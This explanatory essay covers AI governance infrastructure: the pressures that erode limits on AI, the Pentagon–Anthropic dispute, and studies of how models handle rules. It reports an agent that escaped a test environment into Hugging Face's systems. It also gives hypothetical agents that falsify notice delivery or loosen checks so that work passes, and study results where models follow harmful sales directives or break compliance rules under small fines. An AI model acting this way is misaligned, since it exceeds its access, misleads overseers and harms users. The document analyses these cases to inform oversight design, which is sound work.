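# Governance infrastructure for AI in high-stakes uses

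## What is governance infrastructure, and what would it have to withstand?

Governance infrastructure for AI is the set of technical and institutional arrangements that apply a limit to an AI system, check whether the limit holds, and respond when someone breaks it. The limit, called a *constraint*, is a stated bound on what the system may do or what people may use it for. Examples are "no strike without an officer's approval" and "no benefit payment stops without notice to the recipient". Such constraints take effect only through arrangements like a payment system that rejects an unapproved order, an inspector who reads the logs, or a court that can halt the programme.

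Governance infrastructure matters most in *high-stakes deployment*, the use of an AI system where a wrong output or action can cause serious or irreversible harm to people or critical systems. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) lists healthcare diagnostics, law enforcement, financial decisions, critical infrastructure and public administration. Military targeting also belongs on the list, as do AI agents, which use tools to change records, send messages or run programs instead of only answering as a chatbot does.

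Alsayed complains that most governance in these fields is only observation. Organisations produce dashboards, periodic reviews and after-the-fact audits, but none of these determines whether the system may keep running. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) similarly argues that companies have spent heavily on policies and ethics boards and built almost nothing to enforce them. But in a report it cites, 68% of organisations that had suffered a breach had no AI governance policy, so many firms seem to lack the policies as well. Of the six governance controls the report tracked in both 2025 and 2026, five became less widely adopted.

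### Safeguards that someone can stop

A safeguard is *discretionary* if it works only as long as someone who could stop it chooses to continue it. It is *structural* if it stays in force by default and removing it takes a deliberate, visible act.

Most current AI governance is discretionary. NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes a playbook of suggested practices for managing AI risk. It sensibly advises organisations to monitor their systems, prepare for incidents, and let people appeal and override outputs. It also recommends an inventory of AI systems, with resources "according to organizational risk priorities". The organisation sets those priorities, so it can drop the inventory when they change. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed in September 2026, has the same weakness on a larger scale. It calls for internal controls,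 an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Discussing a Trump order on reviewing AI models before release, Just Security raised the general objection that a voluntary regime reaches only the developers who are willing to take part.

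Software can be discretionary, and written law can be structural. A software check is discretionary if an administrator can switch it off from a settings page without leaving a trace, while a statute that forbids an activity until the legislature votes otherwise is structural. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses "structural" more narrowly, for a design in which every database write, message or other outside action must pass through a governance boundary. It cautions that a system built this way will carry out a bad policy just as faithfully as a good one. The same caveat applies to the wider sense, since making a rule durable is only useful if the rule is good.

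### Five pressures on one rule

*Pressure* is any incentive or demand to drop a constraint. Suppose a benefits agency runs an AI system that makes 10,000 recommendations a day to suspend payments. One simple rule governs the system: no payment stops without notice to the recipient and review by a caseworker.

A vendor that holds to a limit can come under *commercial* pressure because it may lose business to one that does not. The agency would face this pressure through its contractor. If the contractor earns a fee on every overpayment recovered, a later software release might send the notice on the day of the suspension. The rule mentions notice but sets no interval, so everyone involved could claim to follow it even if a recipient loses the rent money before the letter arrives.

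*Political* pressure comes from people with authority over the agency. For example, a minister who has promised to cut fraud by spring might allow cases the model scores as near-certain to skip caseworker review until the backlog clears. The exception would have an end date at first, but that date could later be dropped.

*Budgetary* pressure can defeat a rule that nobody opposes. An oversight body can lose its staff, as the Pentagon's civilian protection office did, leaving too few people to apply the rules. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 10,000 reviews a day take about 1,670 hours, which requires roughly 240 caseworkers each reviewing for seven hours. If the team is cut to 120, either each case gets five minutes or half the cases get no review.

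Even the full team can fall behind under the pressure of *operational tempo*, when work has to move faster than people can read. Suppose the model delivers its 10,000 recommendations at nine in the morning and the payment run closes at noon. The 240 caseworkers can properly review about 4,300 of them in that time. A supervisor turns on bulk approval to clear the rest, and from then on every suspension is recorded under a caseworker's name, although fewer than half were properly reviewed.

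The fifth pressure, *task pressure*, falls on the model when its assignment conflicts with the constraint. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reveals the fault. Either change would satisfy the assignment but hide what the scientists need to know. At the benefits agency, an agent with a target for closed cases finds that a notice sent to an old address has bounced. It marks the notice as delivered, or records the suspension as a "payment delay", a category the rule does not mention.

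DeBardeleben illustrates this last pressure with an incident from July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no human had directed each step. On DeBardeleben's reading, the agent kept pursuing its objective after the containment had failed. OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation and had reduced its refusals, so the episode is poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do something similar, but it does show that an agent can cross a boundary without any person asking it to.

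### Three proposed requirements

One proposal is to use *embedded constraints*, which the AI system or the software and hardware around it applies, rather than written rules that people must follow. In the agency's case, the payment software would refuse any suspension that lacked a dated notice and a caseworker's sign-off. This requirement addresses operational tempo and task pressure, because the check runs the same way on the ten-thousandth case as on the first, and the model's target does not affect it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a check must run before an action executes to prevent harm, since a later check can only detect it. This is the argument for *runtime guards*, software outside the model that tests each proposed action against a policy before the action takes effect.

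*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four criteria for when a rule suits enforcement by machine during execution: the harm must be stopped beforehand, the machine can observe the relevant facts, the policy is precise, and applying it takes little social or ethical judgement. The notice requirement in the agency's rule does well on all four once somebody adds an interval. The review requirement does badly on the last, because software can confirm that a caseworker pressed a button but not that she considered the case. A caseworker could therefore pass the check by approving cases in bulk.

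A second requirement is *external validation*, in which a party that neither built nor operates the system checks it automatically, without needing to be asked. An outside body might receive every suspension record each night and compare a sample with postal data and caseworkers' logs. This would mainly guard against commercial pressure, because the contractor, whose fee is at stake, would no longer evaluate its own work. The nightly records would also reveal the minister's temporary exception on the day it began.

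The remaining requirement is oversight that does not lapse when the organisation stops staffing it. Such oversight has to withstand budgetary pressure and the political decisions that often lie behind a budget. When a required check is missing, a *fail-closed* system stops and a *fail-open* system carries on. If the agency's system fails closed, it suspends no one on days when there are no caseworkers, and the treasury that cut the staff keeps paying the benefits. If it fails open, recipients can lose their payments without a caseworker's review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the broader quality as institutional resilience, meaning that arrangements should degrade gracefully under stress, with redundancy and no single point of failure. A hard stop is not a very graceful way to degrade, and an agency that really is paying out on fraudulent claims will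 feel the losses within days.

The requirements match the pressures only loosely, and they match political pressure worst. No safeguard can stop a government that is willing to repeal the rule in public. External validation and durable oversight can at most block less public ways of getting around the rule.

### A test borrowed from foreign investment

US law on foreign investment has a usable test for whether a given constraint would hold. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions for national security risks and can let a risky deal proceed on conditions. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS staff member says that any agreement setting such conditions must by law be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and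 enforceable, and applies those criteria to the White House accord.

The statute supports this, with some qualifications. Under section 4565 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Committee may not make an agreement unless it determines that the agreement resolves the national security concerns. To determine this, it must consider whether the agreement is "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way", and to "enable effective monitoring of compliance with and enforcement of the terms". The four words are therefore covered by three clauses, with monitoring and enforcement joined in the last, and the Committee uses them to judge how the agreement is likely to work. CFIUS's summary is slightly stricter, since it says the Committee must determine that the agreement meets all three.

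An AI constraint is *effective* if full compliance would prevent the harm. Same-day notice fails this test because it protects nobody even when everyone complies. The Department of Justice, which evaluates these agreements, judges effectiveness in light of the parties' incentives, so it would consider the contractor's fee before anyone signed.

A constraint is *verifiable* if someone can establish, for a particular case, whether the operator complied. This is impossible when the constraint's terms are too vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposed framework whose evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions depend on "severe risk" without defining it, and notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. "Review by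 a caseworker" is also too vague to verify until someone specifies what the caseworker must read. A constraint can also be unverifiable because the technical means to check compliance are missing. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not verify nationality in real time and, as DeBardeleben recounts, briefly suspended both models for everyone.

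An agreement must also be *monitorable*, because compliance can be verifiable in principle without anyone checking it. The statute requires a plan for each agreement that names the responsible agency, the method, the frequency of reviews, whether an independent entity will conduct them, and what will happen if the parties do not cooperate. CFIUS's agencies inspect sites and read reports from auditors and from security officers inside the company. The benefits agency would need similar monitoring of its suspension records, by people whose access it cannot withdraw when the results are embarrassing.

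*Enforceable* means that a breach has consequences the violator cannot refuse. CFIUS can impose penalties, demand a plan to fix the breach, require the violator to give notice of further covered deals for five years, or seek an injunction in court. With an AI system, it is also possible to block the forbidden action. The block protects the recipient from a forbidden suspension, and the penalty gives the agency a reason to leave the block in place.

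The accord does poorly on this test. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the former official notes that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement as unfalsifiable. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly. It also doesn't change their commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities.

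The test assesses an agreement when the Committee makes it, but monitoring has to go on for years. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 2024 that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement, and that its agencies had needed more staff as agreements multiplied. The Treasury nearly doubled its team over several years, according to a Biden-era official quoted in MLex (2026), but a later administration could cut it. MLex also quotes an invitation to companies to ask for an agreement's amendment or termination: "Don't be shy telling us." The invitation may be proper, since the statute tells the Committee to end agreements that a threat no longer justifies. Still, an agreement binds a company and its successors until it expires or the Committee ends it "in its sole discretion", so whether the safeguard lasts depends largely on the government.

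### Is this only operations safety under another name?

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the fullest argument for treating governance as infrastructure. Institutions can delegate to human operators partly because operators know before they act that misusing their authority can damage their future. An AI system has no career or standing to lose. Training can improve its behaviour without giving it such a stake, and the people and organisations around it bear the consequences of a bad action. He concludes that autonomous systems should often be governed more like critical infrastructure than like moral actors, with narrow permissions, isolated trial runs, independent approval for sensitive actions, permanent logs, refusal when authorisation is unclear, and a way to undo mistakes. The controls should scale with the assessed risk, so a harmless drafting assistant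 needs few.

Critics might answer that liability already serves this purpose, since the law holds an autopilot's makers and operators responsible for what it does. DeBardeleben accepts most of this but replies that liability applies only after an accident unless the deployer turns it into preventive controls beforehand. He also considers the objection that he is merely renaming the ordinary operations safety of a computing centre. He concedes that the controls are ordinary, but argues that once a system selects and executes its own actions, those controls become the means by which the deployer's responsibility takes effect between an action's proposal and its execution.

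That reply is sound for task pressure, the case he mainly has in mind, where a laboratory wants its simulations to be right and an agent has found a shortcut. It is weaker for the other four pressures. Ordinary operations safety assumes the operator wants the controls to work, but an operator under commercial, political or budgetary pressure, or with a payment run closing at noon, often has a reason to relax them. Governance infrastructure has to add protection against its own operator. For example, the benefits agency could have every control on DeBardeleben's list running in January and switch half of them off by June without any recipient knowing.

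## Why do policies, contracts and pledges give way?

Most limits on AI exist only as text in a contract, company policy or statute. Limits of all three kinds gave way in 2026. The best-documented case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because litigation put both sides' emails in the court record.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied the military with a special version, Claude Gov, under a usage policy looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal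 autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security objection at the time. It cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services in a memo requiring "any lawful use" terms. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that Hegseth gave the department 180 days to add these terms and also told it to use models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military applications. The second instruction could cover refusals built into a model as well as contract clauses.

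Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from sensitive military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

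Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, the day the formal letter reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

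OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. The terms it disclosed permit any lawful use and refer to existing law and policy on surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI's products. By 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using it. Altman later conceded that the original deal was "rushed".

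Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the Pentagon made one designation under a law specific to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic could challenge that designation in an ordinary civil action in California. It made the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applies across federal procurement and sends certain challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August, finding that it exceeded the statute and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit upheld the second by two votes to one on 25 September.

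Neither ruling has ended the dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which remains open according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

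Anthropic has kept its limits but lost most of the use they governed. The Pentagon has cancelled its contracts with the company and may keep removing Claude from its systems. It may also bar contractors from using Claude in their defence work, though ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the appeals ruling does not exclude the company from the rest of the federal government. Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described the refused uses as battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader than the two in the court record.

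### Why contract terms bind weakly

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American approach "regulation by contract". The government negotiates rules on surveillance and lethal force privately with one vendor at a time, and each set of rules binds only the parties that signed it.

The effect of an "any lawful use" clause depends heavily on who interprets "lawful", and the government is the first interpreter and often the only one. If the Pentagon's lawyers conclude that a new kind of data analysis falls outside surveillance law, the analysis can begin that day. Tillipman reads OpenAI's references to existing law as pointers to authorities that the Pentagon itself applies. Some of those authorities are the department's own policies, which it can rewrite. OpenAI replies that the agreement fixes them "as they exist today", but it has not published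 the full text, so outsiders cannot tell how that would work.

Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions, which would have given it its own wording to cite in a dispute, but it could not have enforced them. Lin found that the usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" because the company had no technical means of applying it and could not see how the military used the model. Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

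Suppose a vendor discovered in April that a military unit had used its model for prohibited surveillance in March. Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor generally has to keep performing while it pursues a claim. If it wins, months or years later, it usually gets money, which cannot undo the surveillance. Press reports suggest that many military AI deals are instead "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside the main procurement rules. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, so the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated and may be even worse off. If the model reaches the military inside another company's product, some of the relevant terms may be in a separate contract between the two companies.

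The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's amendment weakens the limit further. If, for example, an analyst asked the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts and received a file that included 4,000 Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody had intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance, because the analyst set out to study a foreigner. The effect on those Americans would be much the same as if the surveillance had been intentional. Tillipman warns that the qualifier may undo the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or requires a process for handling them. Among the dangers Anthropic had raised with the Pentagon was that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended", which a ban on intentional use does little to prevent.

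A vendor can also threaten to leave, but termination stops only future use, and a customer that depends on the product may not let the vendor leave. Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, a military platform made by the software company Palantir, and *The Washington Post* reported that it was generating proposed targets in the war with Iran. The newspaper also reported that commanders relied on it so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Trump's order banned Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time.

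Competition reduces the value of refusing, because a rival may allow the use anyway. Altman told his staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Instead of refusing, a vendor could rely on technical controls that block forbidden actions, and OpenAI points to its own "safety stack" as the main protection. However, the disclosed terms do not specify which side prevails when those controls block a lawful request.

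The same approach could reach civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a vendor's discretionary policies. A contractor at the benefits agency, for example, might have built its software to reject any suspension of benefits without prior notice to the recipient. The contractor can defend that check if a statute requires the notice, but if only its own policy does, the clause could oblige it to remove the check.

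### The government's case

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company for a bad judgement about war. If every supplier could set its own limits on lawful operations, the rules would differ between products and change whenever a board changed its mind. In an earlier ruling, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the department's position as a claim that it, and not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Amodei accepted much of this, writing publicly that military decisions belong to the department, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

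There is also an operational argument. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a software company to respond. A supplier that can switch off or degrade a system during an operation has power over the outcome, whatever its motives, and a military planner has to account for that power even if the supplier promises never to use it. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical software reserving control over lawful military uses.

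The D.C. Circuit majority largely agreed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That view helps explain why the majority gave weight to the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic.

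The argument about mid-operation shutdown is stronger in principle than on the facts. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government eventually dropped its claim that the company had such access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to supply an updated version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, so they have a chance to catch an unwanted refusal before anyone depends on the model. They might miss one because testers cannot try every prompt, which is a reason for better testing and perhaps for keeping a second supplier.

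The law firm also objects that the court's reasoning reaches too far, since a cloud company could also disrupt a service by threatening to cut off a customer for unpaid bills. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic similarly argued in its petition for rehearing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the statute more narrowly and did not think it covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

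Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason for an "any lawful use" clause. Where Congress has not legislated on a use, the clause lets the department that wants to use the system decide, and elected legislators may never hear of the decision. A statute on autonomous weapons would serve the government's own principle better, because elected representatives would set the limit and every vendor would have to work within it. Tillipman also wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions.

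The appeals ruling also creates a problem for embedded constraints, the first of the three proposed requirements. Katsas counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as support for the Pentagon's fear. Moving a limit from the contract into the software makes the limit much harder for the customer to ignore, but if the ruling stands, it may also make the vendor easier to blacklist.

### A company's pledge and a legislature's deadline

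Anthropic dropped a limit of its own in the same week. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models, and had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Version 3.0 removed that pledge and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Nothing in the court record connects the two events.

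Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and report regularly on risk.

The argument is partly reasonable. A pause by one company might well achieve little, and a promise that the company would break under pressure gives false comfort. But Anthropic's rivals were already competing hard when it made the original pledge, and much of the pledge's value lay in promising restraint despite competition. The new condition releases the company when the race is close, which is also when it has the strongest incentive to neglect safeguards. The reports may still help outsiders judge the risk, but they do not oblige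 anyone to stop.

The European Union postponed duties in its AI Act shortly before most of them were due to apply. The Act requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices.

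Supporters of the delay can point out that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and that several member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A hospital that has to prove its diagnostic software meets the law needs to know what counts as proof. If the duties had started on time, careful firms might have spent heavily guessing at what the standards would require, while careless ones waited to see whether anyone would check.

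Critics can reply that the delay rewards those who did not prepare. A person who loses a benefit because of a faulty system in early 2027 will lack protections that the legislature had already promised, and companies now know that a deadline can move if enough of them are unready. The amending law also added protections by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, but these bans mostly protect different people from those who gain from the high-risk duties.

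If the delay was for preparation, the standards and the national authorities should be in place well before December 2027, and the duties should then apply as written. A second postponement, or new exemptions while that work is unfinished, would suggest instead that the duties are being eroded.

### Who could change the rule

The cases differ in who had the power to make the change and in what outsiders could see of it.

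| Limit | Who could change it | How fast | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Both parties by agreement, or the Pentagon alone by changing supplier | Seven weeks from Hegseth's memo to the ban | Public statements and press leaks, then emails after Anthropic sued |
| OpenAI's terms on surveillance | OpenAI and the Pentagon together | About three days | Excerpts that the company chose to release |
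| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic alone | As fast as the company could approve a new version | The old and new policies |
| EU high-risk duties | The European Parliament and member states' governments | About eight months from proposal to law | The proposal, the amendments and the votes |

OpenAI's terms are an exception because they became stricter. Within three days, public protest secured protections that the negotiators had left out. Pressure can weaken a contract, but this case suggests that public attention can also strengthen one. The protections may last only as long as the attention does, and the parties could agree to change the terms again without announcing it.

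Visibility alone did not protect Anthropic's pledge, because anyone could compare the old and new versions but nobody outside the company could stop it from adopting the new one. The EU duties were better protected by their structure, since changing them required a public act by several institutions and gave opponents months to object. They were still postponed, perhaps because they had not yet taken effect. People who lose a working protection can describe what they have lost, but postponing a future duty takes nothing visible away from anyone. A legislature that wants a rule to last might therefore do better to bring a narrow version into force early than to schedule a broad one for later.

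These cases cannot show how long each legal form usually lasts, because they include only conspicuous changes, not contracts that held or statutes that nobody tried to amend. To find out, researchers could collect limits with similar content in different legal forms. For example, a requirement for human approval before a lethal strike might appear in a vendor contract, a department directive or a statute. Researchers would record when each limit took effect and when someone first weakened it, counting postponements, new exemptions and narrower definitions as well as repeals. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments, can include limits that are still intact when the study ends.

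Contracts would be the hardest to study because outsiders often learn of a changed term only after a dispute. Contracts would therefore look more durable than they are unless an auditor with access to the files, such as GAO, counted the changes. The researchers would also need to record enforcement, since a limit can remain in writing for years after inspections end.

Legislatures may reserve statutes for limits that already have wide support, and those limits would probably last longer in any form. Comparing similar US states could help separate the effect of the statute from the effect of that support. Some states might put a rule on AI in public benefits into a statute while others put nearly the same rule into a governor's order or agency guidance, and all of them would face the same vendors and federal pressure. If the statutes outlasted the orders and guidance by only a few months,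 campaigners would have much less reason to spend years getting a law passed.

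## Can a constraint be trained into the model?

Contracts and policies restrain an AI system only if people follow them. A developer can also try to train a limit into the model, so that an agent at the benefits agency declines to suspend a payment without notice even when nobody is checking. Such constraints need no extra software. Judge Katsas thought they supported the Pentagon's fears about Claude.

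### A disposition and a guarantee

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score its answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If answers that respect a limit score well often enough, the model will tend to respect that limit. The organisation deploying the model can add standing instructions, such as "Never suspend a payment without notice", in a *system prompt*, which the model receives before each conversation.

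Neither step installs a rule that the model must look up before acting. The model computes its next words from its training and all the text it is given, which includes both the instruction about notice and a supervisor's message that the backlog must be gone by noon. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, suggest that training instils two drives that can conflict, one towards obeying laws and social norms and the other towards helping the user and saving the company money. A message about a deadline might then strengthen the second drive enough to override the first. They did not test this by training models differently, so it remains a plausible explanation.

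A trained constraint is a tendency that can weaken when the surrounding text changes, so it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Payment software that rejects every suspension without a dated notice comes close to guaranteeing that one rule is followed, provided the software has no bugs and nobody can bypass it.

The difference matters at scale because an agent that respects the limit in 99.9% of cases still makes ten wrongful recommendations among the agency's 10,000 each day. The failures may also cluster. A new target in the system prompt affects every case at once, so a model that had respected the limit for months could violate it thousands of times in one morning.

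### Sales targets against safety warnings

*The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests how far commercial instructions can shift a model's behaviour. Eight models acted as sales or advice assistants in 32 scenarios across healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail, each setting the user's safety against a more profitable product. Petrova and Burden ran each scenario with five system prompts. The mildest was neutral, and the most extreme told the model that revenue was the only metric and to leave out caveats that might make a buyer hesitate. Another model played the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation for "harmful compliance", from 1 if the assistant protected the user to 10 if it fully carried out the harmful directive. Human annotators checked 100 conversations and largely agreed with its scores.

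Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. At the extreme level, six of the eight models scored that high in 17% to 41% of scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. In one failure, Grok 4.1 assured a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions.

The paper also reports a 504% increase in harmful compliance at the extreme level. This is a rise in the average score from 1.08 under the neutral prompt, which is almost the lowest score possible, so it doesn't mean that harmful answers became six times as common. The paper's failure rates are a better guide, and they are hard to reconcile with the average of about 6.5 that the increase implies. Across the eight models, about 22% of conversations at the extreme level scored 7 or more. Even if all of those scored 10, the rest would have to average about 5.5, and they include every conversation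 with Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper describes as safe throughout.

Higher stakes did not make the models more careful. Petrova and Burden rated the potential harm in each scenario from minor to critical. Five models behaved worse as the potential harm rose, and the other three showed no clear relationship. The scenarios also differed in their products and customers, so severity may not be the cause. Okamoto and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in a purchasing task, replacing printer toner with safety equipment such as fire extinguishers and hard hats at the same prices. Compliance with a purchasing rule changed by no more than eight percentage points in almost every condition. An agency should not assume that a model will be more careful when a mistake would leave someone unable to pay their rent.

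The extreme prompt includes an instruction to omit warnings, so it tests obedience to a harmful instruction as well as resistance to commercial pressure. But some of the worst failures came under milder prompts. Under a prompt with only an instruction to highlight premium products when appropriate, Grok 4.1 helped an influencer with 500,000 followers market a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who cannot survive without insulin.

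### Wording, fines and colleagues

Okamoto and colleagues studied a subtler pressure. They asked twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose among five toner suppliers. An environmental rule covered purchases over $1,000, and only two suppliers held the relevant certificate. The cheaper of those two charged $5,200, while the cheapest supplier overall charged $2,800. Each model answered 25 times in each condition. None of the twelve was a Claude model or an OpenAI flagship model.

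Averaged over three wordings of the rule and four levels of penalty, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Under one wording, the rule was explicitly not mandatory, so choosing an uncertified supplier did not break it. A fairer baseline is the version that presented the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine. In that version, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs.

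Some models complied less when the prompt mentioned a small fine. With an audit described as unlikely and the fine set at $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4. If the chance of an audit is about one in five, the expected fine is $480, far less than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where more parentsArrived late after a fine was introduced, apparently because they treated it as a price. Five models stayed at 100% in this condition, so the paper's claim that penalty information substantially lowered compliance in every model is overstated.

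The experiments on social signals used softer wording that mentioned the regulation without commanding anyone to follow it. With a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in only 8% of runs. When the request added that another office had just paid a fine for the same thing, the figure rose to 92%. A manager's note authorising any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty. News that another office had escaped an audit had less effect, with a statistically significant drop in compliance in only two models.

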